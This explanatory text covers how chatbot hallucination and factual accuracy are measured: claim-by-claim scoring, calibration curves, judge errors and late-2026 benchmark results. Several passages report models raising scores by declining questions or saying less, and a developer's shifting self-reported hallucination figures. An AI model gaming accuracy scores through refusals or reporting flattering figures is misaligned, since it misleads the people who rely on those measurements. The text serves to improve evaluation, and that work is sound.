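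The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Model A has a rate of 100%, even though 60% of its answers are correct. Model B has a rate of 17%.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

FActScore, a method from 2023, scores long answers such as biographies. A language model splits each answer into single claims, a search program retrieves evidence for each claim, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and the tested model's score is the average over all its answers. The four-claim description of the Alder Street bridge would score 75% because one claim, the date, is wrong.

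Later methods changed each step. FActScore was designed for biographies, and on other kinds of answer its splitter often produces claims that nobody can check, such as "It opened in March" with no indication of what "it" is. VeriScore's splitter aims to keep only claims that can be checked. WildHalu, a test that covers 500 subjects, including people and places, uses Google results as evidence because about half of its subjects have no Wikipedia page.

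A refusal contains no claims, so the developer has to decide how to score it. Becker and colleagues follow a common practice and count it as fully supported. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies in which half the claims have support, so it scores 50%. After training, it declines 60 of the requests and writes the other 40 biographies no better than before. Its new score is

(60 × 100% + 40 × 50%) / 100 = 80%

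The score has risen by 30 points without any improvement in the biographies.

This had a large effect on the results for Recall Rewrite, whose model declined to write about half of the biographies. It scored 76.4%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Without refusals, the averages are about 52% and 34%, so refusals account for more than half of the gap.

Refusals can also make a model seem to have improved when it hasn't. On WildHalu, the open model OLMo 3 7B scored 75.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.5% after preference training, but its refusals also rose from 7 to 25. Without the refusals, both versions average about 75.3%.

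Even with refusals left out, a model can raise its score by saying less, so the developer should also report the number of supported claims. The Recall Rewrite model and Alibaba's own chatbot version of the same Qwen model had similar scores on biographies (76.4% and 79.3%) and declined a similar number of requests (252 and 243). But Alibaba's version made 6,100 supported claims, while the Recall Rewrite model made only 2,561.

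### Errors of automatic judges

Large tests rely on language models to grade answers. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried, including GPT-5. Short answers are relatively easy to grade against a reference answer. Claim-by-claim scoring can go wrong when the program splits the answer into claims, finds the evidence or judges it. Becker and colleagues warn that errors are especially likely with vague, obscure and specialised claims.

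Suppose a judge accepts 97% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If a share t of a chatbot's claims is true, the judge will accept

0.97t + 0.10(1 − t)

With t at 60%, the judge reports 62%. A developer who has measured the two error rates can reverse the calculation to recover the true figure:

t = (share accepted − 0.10) / (0.97 − 0.10)

Using the same judge before and after training doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If training makes the chatbot's false claims more convincing, the judge may start to accept 20% of them. Measured accuracy would then rise by 4 points to 66%, although the share of claims that are true would still be 60%. The developer should therefore have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version of the chatbot.

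### Drawing and checking a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows whether a chatbot's confidence matches how often it is right. The developer asks the chatbot for an answer and a confidence level on every question, including those it would normally decline. The developer then sorts the answers into groups by confidence and works out the share of correct answers in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

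| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 50% | 100 | 35% | 30% | 9 points |
| 50% to 70% | 100 | 60% | 52% | 10 points |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 6 points |
| Above 90% | 600 | 97% | 85% | 3 points |

The developer draws the curve by plotting average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated chatbot's points would lie on the diagonal. All four points fall below it, which suggests overconfidence, but the first two gaps are within the margin of error. The last gap is larger than the margin of error, with about one in seven answers wrong at 97% confidence.

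A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.5 points

This figure can hide problems. If the chatbot is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography, the two errors may cancel out within a group, so the developer should draw a curve for each subject. A chatbot that is right 73% of the time could also get a perfect result by reporting 73% confidence in every answer, which wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The developer needs to check that the chatbot reports higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A developer who adjusts the confidence levels to fit the curve needs to test the adjusted version on new questions.

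A developer can also estimate a chatbot's confidence by asking it the same question several times. If it answers March 21 in six attempts out of ten, the developer can record its confidence in that date as 60%. This measures the chatbot's consistency, so a curve based on it shows how well consistency predicts accuracy.

A model can be good at recognising which questions it can't answer, even if it answers few correctly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence. Similarly, in the 2025 AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%.

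### Results for the newest models

In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest combined score and accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised version of the test. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates for OpenAI's newest models and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy. The figures marked "about", "under", "over" or "at most" below are calculated from the published ones.

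| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | under 79% | over 12% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | at most 66% | at most 4% | 4% |

Fable's combined score is 67, so it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It doesn't answer correctly on 21 of the 100, so wrong answers make up about 57% of those cases. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three, so its combined score was at most 64. With that score and so few wrong answers, it was right on at most about two-thirds of the questions.

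The better choice depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If Gemini 4 Carbon were right on 60% of questions, it would be wrong on about 1.6%, and it would score higher than Fable if the penalty for each wrong answer were more than about 1.8 points. The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to which model is better. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined nearly every question it couldn't get right.

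Models have improved a lot on this test. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the older question set. The revised version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable's 67 on that version may therefore understate the progress since then.

The change of questions also makes some comparisons unreliable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra answered a different and harder set of questions, so its rate of 59% doesn't show that hallucination has become more common again.

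A higher combined score can also come with more guessing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

These figures don't estimate how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis deliberately selects difficult questions. Fable's results also include answers from another Claude model, which takes over when Fable declines a question for safety reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions for the earlier Fable 5. A refusal doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge, but how testers count refusals can greatly change its score. In tests by the company Vals AI, described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science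 questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused, and 56% when the refusals counted as failures.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's own test gave a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra than the 51% from Artificial Analysis. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company first published a rate of 4.2%, changed it to 2% within hours, and had changed it back by the following evening. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and set-up, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance.

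The 4.2% and the 51% don't necessarily conflict, since the questions differ and the Artificial Analysis rate leaves out every question the model got right. But outsiders can't easily reconcile them. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gives barely any details about its hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. That number matters because chance alone could produce a gap of about 2 points between two separate samples of 500 answers, roughly the difference between 4.2% and 2%, but would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.7 points between samples of 5,000.

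OpenAI also states that its published scores are the highest across all effort settings. Reporting the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate performance, so a developer who wants to measure a change should choose the setting before running the test.

### Answers from memory and answers with web search

AA-Omniscience gives models no documents or tools, so it measures only what they can recall. Many people use chatbots that can search the web. A chatbot that can't recall when the Alder Street bridge opened may still find the town's records, but it may also find the page with the misprint. A test with search therefore measures how well the chatbot finds, chooses and reads sources, as well as what it knows.

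What a model has memorised still matters when it can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the terms and acronyms in a question to search for the right thing. It also has to recognise when it needs to search, so they suggest that a model with little knowledge but good calibration may work well with search tools.

A developer should test each version of the chatbot with search on and with search off, and report the results separately. If training raises accuracy only when search is on, the chatbot has probably become better at using sources. If accuracy rises only when search is off, training may have improved recall of facts that a search would have found anyway. Every version should search the same set of web pages, because otherwise an improvement caused by a new page could look like an effect of training.

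### Finding out which training step made the difference

Scores for finished models can't show which part of their training caused an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The model's lower hallucination rate could come from any of these, or from a combination.

When developers of open models release a version after each training stage, researchers can compare accuracy between stages. In Becker's tests of OLMo 3 7B on biographies, the model made 4,638 supported claims after supervised fine-tuning, 5,230 after preference training and 4,860 after reinforcement learning. Unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200 and then 4,500. The later stages therefore removed many unsupported claims and added few supported ones. But each stage used different data and a different method, so these figures don't show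 whether human judgements were responsible.

A controlled comparison starts several copies of the same model and changes one thing at a time. To test the value of raters' marks, a developer could train one copy on the real marks and another on the same answers with the marks shuffled. The shuffling should cover only answers that state a fact, so that "I don't know" goes unrewarded in both cases. A third copy could use marks that experts had checked against documents. The results might look like this:

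| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Shuffled marks | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| Raters' marks | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Marks checked against documents | 63% | 35% | 2% |

Training on raters' marks raised the share of correct answers by 5 points and the share of wrong answers by 3. The copy trained on shuffled marks shows that much of this change came from learning to answer instead of declining. Compared with that copy, the model trained on real marks had a share of correct answers 3 points higher and a share of wrong answers 3 points lower. The last row shows that better marks would have helped more.

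The developer should give the copies the same questions and the same number of updates, and repeat each run several times because training involves chance. Even careful experiments can leave something uncontrolled, such as the length of the training answers in Becker's experiment with known and unknown claims.
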